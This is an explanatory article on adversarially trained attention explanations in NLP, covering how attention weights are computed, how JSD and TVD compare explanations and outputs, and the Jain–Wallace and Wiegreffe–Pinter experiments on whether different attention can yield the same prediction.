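# Adversarially trained explanations: can a model's explanation change while its output stays the same?

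## What attention weights are, and how two explanations are compared

In machine learning, an explanation of a prediction is an account of what in the input, or inside the model, led to the output. For models that process text, the explanation is often a heatmap, a copy of the text with darker shading on the words that supposedly mattered more. An adversarially trained explanation is an alternative to such an account that researchers search for, or train a model to produce, while keeping the prediction nearly the same.

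*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows two heatmaps of the same negative film review, in which the shading represents attention weights. The shading is on "waste" in one and "was" in the other, but the model's score is 0.01 both times, on a scale from 0 (fully negative) to 1 (fully positive). If the second heatmap is as good an explanation as the first, it's hard to see what anyone learned from the first. If it's worse, the reason must come from something other than the score, which is the same for both. To compare the two explanations, it helps to know how a model computes attention weights and what it does with them.

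### From words to a score

The models in the 2019 dispute are small and sort a text into one of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give the formula for the typical attention layer, and Jain and Wallace describe the parts around it. The models turn a text into a score in six steps.

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which here are roughly words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A word has the same embedding wherever it stands.
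2. An encoder turns the embeddings into hidden states h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, one vector for each of the n tokens. The usual encoder in this debate is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that runs through the text once from each end and carries a memory along as it goes.
3. A small network computes a score for each hidden state: eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ). Training sets the matrix W and the vector v, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.
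4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)). No weight is negative and together they sum to 1. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
5. The model averages the hidden states with these weights: c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ.
6. An output layer turns the average into a prediction: ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is another trained vector and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a score between 0 and 1.

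For tasks with two texts, such as answering a question about a news story, step 3 also uses a query, a vector q that represents the question. The score becomes v · tanh(W hᵢ + W_q q), so the same story gets different weights for different questions. A film review on its own has no query, so designers either drop the W_q q term or replace it with a trained constant.

Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe much the same sequence for images, sound and graphs as well as text, and they take each weight as a direct indication of how important its vector is relative to the others. It's a natural reading, since a bigger weight does mean a bigger share of the average. But the output layer doesn't use the shares as such. Put step 5 into step 6 and the number that goes into the sigmoid is

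α₁(θ · h₁) + α₂(θ · h₂) + … + αₙ(θ · hₙ).

Each token contributes its weight times θ · hᵢ, which can be thought of as the push of that hidden state towards a positive verdict. Suppose a text has three tokens with pushes of 2, −1 and 2. Weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give 1.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and a score of about 0.80. Weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) give 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.4, which is also 1.4. The heatmap highlights the start of the text in the first case and the end in the second, but the score is the same because the first and third hidden states have the same push.

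The hidden states in LSTM models tend to resemble one another. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. A conicity of 1 means that every vector points the same way. Across their datasets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. For IMDb film reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. Weighted averages of such similar vectors will be much alike even when the weights are very different.

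### Why a hidden state is not a word

A heatmap shades word i according to αᵢ, the weight the model applied to the hidden state hᵢ. This is accurate only if hᵢ represents word i alone. But an LSTM is a contextual encoder, designed to mix information between tokens before attention is applied, so hᵢ also carries information about other words. In "not a good film.", for example, the hidden state at "good" may include information about "not", and the one at the full stop may reflect the sentiment of the whole sentence. A heavy weight on the full stop would then be a weight on the whole sentence, although the heatmap would highlight only the full stop.

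Mohankumar and colleagues added up the attention that their ordinary LSTM models gave to each part of speech. On Amazon reviews, punctuation made up 10.5% of the tokens but received 34.0% of the attention. On Yelp reviews, it made up 11.0% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the attention. They suggest this may be because hidden states summarise the context instead of representing their own words.

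In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in another kind of contextual encoder, the transformer, which stacks many attention layers. They used the twelve-layer version of BERT, a transformer language model. For each hidden state, they measured how strongly it responded to a small change in each input token, then calculated what share of the total response was to the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last, so by the last layer nearly 90% of a typical hidden state's sensitivity was to other tokens.

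That doesn't mean the word has vanished. The texts in the experiment were 58 tokens long on average, so an even split would give each token under 2%, and 10.7% is several times as much. A simple linear map from the last layer back to the embeddings also picked out the right token 93% of the time. The word is still recognisable in its hidden state, then, but it has a lot of company, and the attention weight doesn't separate the two. (These percentages belong to BERT. The LSTM classifiers mix tokens too, but nobody should carry the figures over.)

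For contrast, Jain and Wallace also built models whose encoder passes each embedding through the same layer separately. In these models, hᵢ depends only on word i, so a weight on the hidden state is a weight on the word.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers want explanations to be faithful and plausible, and the dispute over attention is hard to follow without distinguishing the two. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. These definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), and most later work uses them.

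They also imagine a question-answering system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. It shades random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it will soon trust the answers with the nicer-looking heatmaps and so make better decisions, even though the shaded words played no special part in any of the answers. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible. If the state at the full stop does hold a summary of the review, then a heatmap with most of its shading on the full stop accurately shows which vector the model relied on, but readers are unlikely to find it convincing.

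Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. People can judge whether it is plausible. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful will leave something out.

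Recent measurements support the distinction, though not conclusively. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction is preserved. They repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size and count how often the explanation's tokens do better. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they compared this win rate with the overlap between the chosen words and those marked by human annotators. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three language models. They would have detected a strong correlation, but could easily have missed one below about 0.14, which they estimate is the smallest they could reliably detect with about 400 examples per model.

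In the same work, whether one Llama model's attention weights counted as faithful on that task depended on the test. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% when the experimenters deleted the remaining words, but 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples.

### Measuring how far apart two explanations are

To claim that an explanation changed while the output didn't, one needs one distance measure for explanations and another for outputs. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replies to Jain and Wallace and uses the same two measures they did, which makes the two papers' results easier to compare.

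For outputs the measure is total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between the scores:

TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ (|ŷ₁ − ŷ′₁| + |ŷ₂ − ŷ′₂| + …), with one term for each output score.

If a model gives one score per class, and the scores move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3), the TVD is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and the largest possible value is 1. With a single score for "positive", as in step 6 above, the sum has only one term, so the same move from 0.8 to 0.7 has a TVD of 0.05, and the largest possible value is 0.5. Jain and Wallace list a sigmoid output for their two-class tasks, so a TVD of 0.01 in their film-review experiments means that the score moved by 0.02. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe their setup as equivalent but write of a softmax output, and with two softmax scores a TVD of 0.01 would mean a move of 0.01. A small TVD also doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays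 the same. For example, a score that moves from 0.495 to 0.505 crosses the line between negative and positive.

For attention weights the measure is built on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Given two lists of weights p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ).

It is zero when the lists agree and grows as q puts little weight where p puts a lot. It has two awkward features. The order matters: between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) the value is 0.51 one way round and 0.37 the other. And it becomes infinite if q has a zero where p doesn't. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) gets rid of both by comparing each list with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and averaging the results:

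JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

Take the two sets of weights from the three-token example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Their midpoint is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). For the first list,

- 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.392
- 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0
- 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.139

which add up to 0.253. The second list is the mirror image of the first and gives 0.253 as well, so the JSD is 0.253. The TVD between the outputs, in that example, was zero.

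The JSD is largest when no token has a nonzero weight in both lists. Each nonzero weight is then twice its midpoint, so its logarithm is ln 2. Since the weights in each list sum to 1, the JSD is also ln 2, about 0.693, regardless of the number of tokens. A nearly complete swap, from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), gives a JSD of about 0.46.

JSD compares the attention weights at each position and ignores what the words mean. Moving weight from "waste" to "awful" therefore counts exactly as much as moving it from "waste" to "was", even though a reader would interpret the heatmaps before and after the first change in almost the same way.

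### Three ways to change an explanation

Experimenters can obtain a second explanation without changing the prediction by overwriting the explanation in a trained model, retraining the model, or altering the input. The results can look alike, but the procedures hold different things constant.

Overwriting is the most direct method. The experimenter replaces the weights from step 4 with other numbers and runs steps 5 and 6 again, leaving the text, the trained parameters and the hidden states unchanged. Jain and Wallace did this for one text at a time. Since the scoring in step 3 no longer determines the weights, the substitutes may be weights that the model would never compute for any input. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) discounts the method for this reason.

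Retraining changes much more. Wiegreffe and Pinter took an ordinarily trained model, the base model, and trained a second one, the adversary, to match its predictions while giving different attention weights. Both models have the same architecture and use the same texts, but their parameters differ, and so do their hidden states and attention weights. Their predictions agree only as closely as the training could make them. The adversary does compute its attention weights in the normal way, with a single set of parameters for every text. But it is a different model, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* objects that studying it no longer means studying the model that people wanted explained.

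*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) compares two kinds of adversary, one that keeps the base model's parameters frozen and one that learns all its parameters from scratch. Both reached a high JSD from the base model's attention, but the frozen one lost a lot of accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a model trained from scratch can distribute information differently across its hidden states. If so, the fifth hidden state may hold different information in the adversary than in the base model, and a JSD between their attention weights compares positions that no longer correspond.

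Experimenters can alter the input while keeping the model's parameters and the explanation method fixed. They look for a small change to the input that changes the explanation but barely changes the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test by Kindermans and colleagues that adds a constant shift to the input and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned the idea into a general requirement that small perturbations of the input should not alter an explanation. This approach suits images better than text, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "waste" can't be changed by one percent. The hidden states can also change here, so a defender of the explanation can reply that the model processed the altered image differently.

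## Searching a trained model for alternative attention weights

Jain and Wallace set two requirements for using attention weights as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They argue that if the prediction stays the same, the new weights are just as plausible an explanation as the old ones.

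The experiments used ten datasets. Seven are for sorting texts into two classes: sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDb) by sentiment, tweets by whether they mention a bad reaction to a drug, newsgroup posts by whether they are about hockey or baseball, news articles by whether they cover business or the world, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one about diabetes and one about acute or chronic anaemia. Two are for question answering, one based on CNN news articles and the other, bAbI, on short artificial stories. The last, SNLI, is for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with an attention layer. On the two-class tasks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.61 for the tweets to 0.96 for the business and world news.

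### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the TVD between the outputs before and after deleting a single word, calculated for each word in turn.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the measures agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings.

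| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
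| World or business news | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, tasks 1 to 3 | 8, 67, 421 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.76 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

(The correlations are averages over the test texts. Several values in one cell belong to the different classes, or in the bAbI row to the three tasks.)

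The averaging encoder doesn't mix tokens, so hᵢ depends only on word i. Its correlations are much higher, and the formula for the gradient suggests why. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient for word i in this model is proportional to

αᵢ × (the sensitivity of θ · hᵢ to word i),

so attention is one of its two factors. In a BiLSTM, word i can affect every hidden state, and the gradient is proportional to a sum over all of them:

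α₁ × (the sensitivity of θ · h₁ to word i) + … + αₙ × (the sensitivity of θ · hₙ to word i).

A word with hardly any attention can still have a large gradient, because the hidden states around it carry some of its information. A low correlation in the BiLSTM is therefore evidence against reading a heatmap as a map of important words, but much weaker evidence that the weights rank the hidden states incorrectly. Jain and Wallace expected the averaging encoder to show a higher correlation, but they doubt that explaining such a simple model is very useful.

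Kendall's τ has a weakness here too. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which make 15,931 pairs, and in most pairs probably neither word matters much by either measure. The order of those two words is close to noise, but each pair counts as much as one with "waste" in it. Jain acknowledged in a blog post that this long tail can artificially depress the correlation. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) later summarised the post in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk about the dispute. Jain and Wallace had also warned in their paper that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of their work convincing and aimed their published criticism at the experiments with substitute weights.

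### Shuffling the weights

The simplest of these experiments keeps the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffles the existing attention weights among the tokens. Jain and Wallace did this 100 times for each text and took the median TVD between the new predictions and the original. For the review containing "waste", the median was 0.006.

In many texts, the prediction barely changed even though one token had initially received a large share of the attention. This would be expected if the hidden states are as similar as Mohankumar and colleagues found.

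The exceptions included patients with diabetes, for whom shuffling often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few tokens in the discharge summary are very reliable signs of the disease, so the score drops when the model stops attending to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the predictions for the CNN questions were also harder to preserve.

### Searching for the most different weights

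A random shuffle may happen to be harmful when some other set of weights would not be. Jain and Wallace therefore searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the original that still give nearly the same prediction. Write α for the original weights, ŷ for the original prediction, and α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ for k alternatives with predictions ŷ⁽¹⁾, …, ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾. The problem is to maximise

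JSD(α⁽¹⁾, α) + … + JSD(α⁽ᵏ⁾, α) + [1 / (k(k − 1))] × (the sum of JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾) over all pairs i < j)

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i.

The JSDs from α push the alternatives away from the original weights, and the sum over pairs pushes them away from one another, so the search doesn't find the same answer k times. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more output scores, so small changes in each can add up to a large TVD.

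A hard limit is awkward for gradient-based optimisation, so in practice they replaced it with a penalty of

(500/k) × (the sum of max(0, TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) − ε) over all i),

which is zero for any alternative within the tolerance. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign, but since the aim is to maximise the total, it has to be subtracted.) At the end, they discarded alternatives that had overshot ε and recorded the largest JSD among the rest.

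They report these JSDs as histograms, one for each dataset, without averages. For many texts the value is close to the maximum of about 0.69, so the search moved almost all the attention to tokens that had hardly any before. Finding very different weights was only slightly harder when the original attention was concentrated on one token, and every dataset had many such texts where very different weights still gave the same output. Diabetes was again the exception, with low JSDs for patients who had the disease and high JSDs for those who didn't.

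Some alternative weights are less strange than their JSD suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the question-answering examples, the new weights select another occurrence of the correct word. In one bAbI example, the question is "Where is Sandra?" and the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", so "garden" occurs twice. JSD treats a shift of weight from one "garden" to the other like a shift between any other two words.

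### Why there are always alternatives

For a model with one output, simple algebra guarantees that alternative weights exist. Suppose a text has T tokens. A set of weights gives the original score if it satisfies two equations:

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T = 1

α₁(θ · h₁) + α₂(θ · h₂) + … + α_T(θ · h_T) = z,

where z is the number that originally went into the sigmoid. There are T unknowns, and each equation removes one dimension, which leaves a family of T − 2 dimensions. (If all the pushes θ · hᵢ are equal, the second equation holds automatically and T − 1 dimensions remain.) The weights must also be at least zero, which limits the size of the family. But softmax weights are always above zero to begin with, so with three or more tokens there is always some room to move.

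With three tokens the family is a line. Take pushes of 3, 1 and −1.

- Weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) give 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.0.
- Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give 1.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 2.0.
- Weights of (0.75, 0, 0.25) give 2.25 + 0 − 0.25 = 2.0.

The sigmoid of 2.0 is 0.881, so the prediction is 0.881 each time. The attention weights that give this prediction all have the form (0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t), with t from 0 to 0.25. For an average IMDb review, which has 179 tokens, the family of such weights has 177 dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point without algebra, saying that the search's success is unsurprising because there are 179 numbers to combine into one.

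The alternatives may still be close to the original weights. For original weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the most distant alternative is (0.75, 0, 0.25), with a JSD of only 0.125. With original weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the first weight could only range from 0.97 to 0.985. A JSD near the ceiling requires tokens that originally received almost no attention but can together produce the same score. If two such tokens, with pushes of 3 and 1, are added to the example, putting half the attention on each gives 2.0 again, and the JSD is about 0.69. A long review is likely to contain suitable tokens. A diabetes summary may not, if only a few hidden states push strongly towards the diagnosis, which would explain the low JSDs for those patients.

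The tolerance lets the search accept even more sets of weights, especially when the model is confident. The review with "waste" had a score of 0.01, and with a single sigmoid output, a TVD of 0.01 allows the score to rise to 0.03. Any weights whose total push is below about −3.5 keep the score within that limit. If the hidden state at "was" has a push that low by itself, it can take all of the attention. Adding classes reduces the number of acceptable weights, because each additional output score adds another equation, which may partly explain why the CNN predictions were harder to preserve.

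None of this depends on how the model computed its weights or on what its hidden states contain. The same T − 2 dimensions exist for the averaging encoder, where a weight on a hidden state is a weight on a word. So the existence of alternatives can't show whether a model's attention is informative. The distance the search can reach is more informative because it varies from text to text, and Jain and Wallace suggest it as a measure of how reliable the weights are.

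### The objections and the reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter object, first, that the search detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector v together with the encoder and the output layer, but the search ignores W and v and treats each weight as a free number. It also starts afresh for each text, so across the 4,356 reviews in the IMDb test set it could choose roughly 780,000 weights without having to find a single W and v that would produce them all. In one review, which includes the words "brilliant and moving performances", it put all the attention on a single arbitrary token. Perhaps no trained model would do that and still classify the other reviews correctly. The experiments don't settle this because they never produced such a model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter went on to train one. They also wanted to know how much attention varies between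 ordinary training runs, a baseline that Jain and Wallace lacked.

Their other objection is that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. In the three-token example, the first token contributes 1.8 of the total of 2.0 under the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). That remains true whether or not the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) would also give 2.0.

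Jain and Wallace say the alternative is as plausible as the original explanation, not that "was" is the real reason for the negative verdict. They also say that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. That doesn't follow, because the two heatmaps describe different calculations, only one of which the model carried out, and "waste" could be responsible in one and "was" in the other. A better argument would be that the heatmap can mislead readers. Someone who sees "waste" in dark shading will probably conclude that the verdict depended on the model attending to that word. If the model could have attended to "was" instead and given the same score, that conclusion is wrong, even though the heatmap shows the correct weights.

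Wiegreffe and Pinter first made their case in a blog post, and Jain replied in one of his own. According to the summary by Jain and Wiegreffe, Jain agreed that researchers should examine the attention layer as a whole and not a single heatmap, but asked why, in that case, they illustrate their papers with heatmaps of a few examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but wanted to know whether attention shows which one the model used. He added that he and Wallace had assumed an explanation must be faithful and should have made this clearer.

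Some of the disagreement comes from whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. If it only has to be plausible, Wiegreffe and Pinter say, there's no reason it should be the only one, and it should be tested by asking people. If it has to be faithful, they consider the demand for a single explanation well defined and think it's useful to look for alternatives, provided a real model produces them. Grimsley (2020) is more pessimistic than either side, arguing from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations at all, although other kinds of explanation may be possible.

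The 2023 talk was at a workshop whose organisers had invited researchers with conflicting results to reflect on them together, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. By then Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM models can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model.

### Erasing weights

One way to approach Jain's question is to remove the states with the most attention and check whether the decision changes. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace. They set one or more attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer on the result. Because the hidden states don't change, the test measures the importance of hidden states, not of words. Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard that attention should meet.

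In the three-token example, erasing the largest weight turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0, 0.75, 0.25). The total push falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the score from 0.881 to 0.622, but the text still counts as positive. Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions and IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten classes. In their main models, which apply attention to whole sentences, they compared erasing the largest weight with erasing a random one. Erasing the largest nearly always affected the output scores at least as much. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision.

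They then erased weights one at a time until the decision flipped. Erasing the largest weights first usually flipped it sooner than a random order, but often later than erasing first the weights with the largest gradients, where a small increase would most strengthen the model's decision. In every model with a contextual encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. With a single output, the gradient for αᵢ is proportional to the push θ · hᵢ, which attention weights leave out, so a hidden state can have a large weight and hardly any push.

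Serrano and Smith also overwrite weights, so the objection about detached weights applies to them to some degree. The objection about exclusivity doesn't, because they test whether the attention ranking is right, not whether it is the only possible one. Their test doesn't assume the gradient ranking is correct, because any smaller set of states it finds that flips the decision shows that the attention ranking hadn't found the smallest set.

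The number of tokens Serrano and Smith had to remove before the decision flipped depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, which read the whole text as an LSTM does, they often had to remove a large share of the tokens, even when the model was choosing between ten classes. When they applied attention directly to words and used an encoder that reaches only two tokens to either side, they had to remove far fewer. With no encoder they had to remove fewer still, and ranking tokens by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Even then, ranking tokens by the product of weight and gradient often flipped the decision with fewer removals than either.

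## Training a second model to predict the same and attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models on four of the earlier tasks: IMDb film reviews, the shorter SST sentences, and the hospital summaries about diabetes and about anaemia. They wanted to find out whether a trained model could compute the kind of attention weights that Jain and Wallace had to impose.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first train the base model in the usual way, on texts with correct labels, and save its predictions and attention weights. Their published code then trains the adversary using only a dataset, a number called λ, and the base model's saved output.

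### The loss function

Training changes the adversary's parameters in small steps that reduce a quantity called the loss. For a single text, the loss is

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where a stands for the adversary and b for the base model. The first term is zero when the two models give the same scores and grows as the scores drift apart. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the adversary's attention moves away from the base model's. If λ is zero, only the predictions matter.

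This formula doesn't include the correct labels. If the base model gives a positive review a score of 0.2, the adversary's loss is lowest when it also gives the review 0.2. Nothing in the loss guarantees that the adversary classifies new texts correctly, so Wiegreffe and Pinter had to check its F1 separately.

λ works as an exchange rate between the two terms. Take a text with three tokens, where the base model's weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the adversary's are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The KL term is

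0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.195 + 0 + 1.362 = 1.167.

With λ = 0.0008, this reduces the loss by about 0.0009, so swapping the weights lowers the total loss only if it raises the TVD by less than that. With λ = 0.01, swapping lowers the total loss as long as the TVD rises by less than about 0.012.

For training, Wiegreffe and Pinter used KL, and they used JSD only to report the results. The two behave very differently once the attention has moved a long way. For given base weights, the KL term is largest when the adversary puts all its attention on the one token that the base model attended to least. If that token had a weight of b, the KL is ln(1/b), which has no upper limit. A token with a base weight of 0.001 gives a KL of 6.9, and one with a base weight of 0.000001 gives 13.8. The JSD is about 0.69 in both cases. So the loss keeps falling as the adversary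 moves its attention from nearly ignored tokens to even more thoroughly ignored ones, although by JSD the heatmap has already changed as much as it can. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, point out that this is why the formula needs λ at all. Without a small multiplier, the KL term would swamp the TVD. (They later replaced KL with JSD and dropped λ.)

### One model for every text

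The search started afresh for each review, but the adversary uses the same calculation to compute attention weights for every review. If training raises the weight on "was" in one review, it will probably do so in many others, including some where "was" is useless.

This restriction makes the task harder mainly because the adversary can't adjust its parameters to each test review. It learns from the 25,000 training reviews and then has to match the base model's predictions on 4,356 others. The search works directly on the test reviews, so it can try out weights on a review and compare each result with the base model's prediction for that review. The number of parameters is less of a limit, since a network of this size has several hundred thousand.

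The adversary has more freedom in another way, because its hidden states can change too. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, the LSTM adversary's accuracy on IMDb was 0.76 with the base model's frozen parameters and 0.90 when trained from scratch, the same as the base model. The JSD was 0.67 both times. On the hockey and baseball posts, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91, again with a JSD of 0.67 for both. A two-layer transformer showed the same pattern on IMDb, with accuracies of 0.71 and 0.87.

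When the hidden states are fixed, suitable attention weights exist for many individual texts, but no single rule seems to choose them well across a whole dataset. A retrained encoder can avoid this problem by moving the useful information to the positions the adversary attends to.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) trained adversaries with the same loss and tested whether the hidden states with the most attention also held the most information about the output. They grouped the most attended hidden state from every text, then the second most attended, and so on, and estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output (roughly, how much knowing the hidden state tells you about the output). In the ordinary models, the ranking by attention closely followed the ranking by information.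 In the adversaries, the correlation between the two rankings, which has a maximum of 1, was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower, depending on the dataset. The adversaries attended to different positions, but those positions now held most of the information. This makes it harder to call the adversary's attention wrong, since it may accurately describe the adversary's own hidden states.

### How well the adversaries did

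For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with a range of λ values and picked the one with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The last two columns give the figures for λ = 0, where the second model was trained only to imitate the base model's predictions.

| Dataset | λ | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD | TVD at λ = 0 | JSD at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
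| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.008 | 0.056 |

The adversaries classify the texts about as well as the base models. Two of them have a slightly higher F1, but this probably means little, because training runs vary and their scores are the best of several runs.

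If an adversary took all the weight away from some tokens, gave it to tokens that had none, and left the other weights alone, the JSD would be s × ln 2, where s is the share of the total weight moved. A JSD of 0.405 would then mean moving 58% of the attention, and 0.514 would mean moving 74%. The real adversaries surely shift weight in messier ways, and these values are averages over the test texts, but the heatmaps have clearly changed a lot.

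Retraining a network never reproduces its predictions exactly, so there's some TVD even at λ = 0, when nothing in the loss favours different attention. On IMDb, this accounts for 0.011 of the total TVD of 0.014, so moving the attention adds 0.003. It also adds 0.003 on diabetes, 0.004 on SST and 0.009 on anaemia.

When λ = 0, the second model only has to match the base model's predictions, and its attention is still quite close to the base model's, with a JSD between 0.04 and 0.10. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, object to the protocol on these grounds. An adversary that has to repeat the base model's mistakes will probably rely on similar patterns in the data and therefore attend to similar words, which in their view severely limits the search. They would presumably expect a model trained on the correct labels to find other attention weights more easily, so the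 protocol may understate how freely attention can vary among good classifiers.

### Turning up λ

The full results for IMDb show what happens as the pressure to attend elsewhere increases.

| λ | F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0001 | 0.907 | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| 0.0002 | 0.906 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0005 | 0.905 | 0.016 | 0.141 |
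| 0.0007 | 0.902 | 0.015 | 0.309 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
| 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.039 | 0.691 |

Up to λ = 0.0002, the attention hardly changes. Between 0.0004 and 0.0008, the JSD climbs to 0.405, with one dip, while the TVD stays around 0.015. At 0.001, the JSD is 0.615, close to its maximum of 0.693, and the F1 is still no lower than the base model's. The F1 doesn't fall noticeably until λ = 0.005, when it drops to 0.888. By then, the adversary's attention has almost no overlap with the original.

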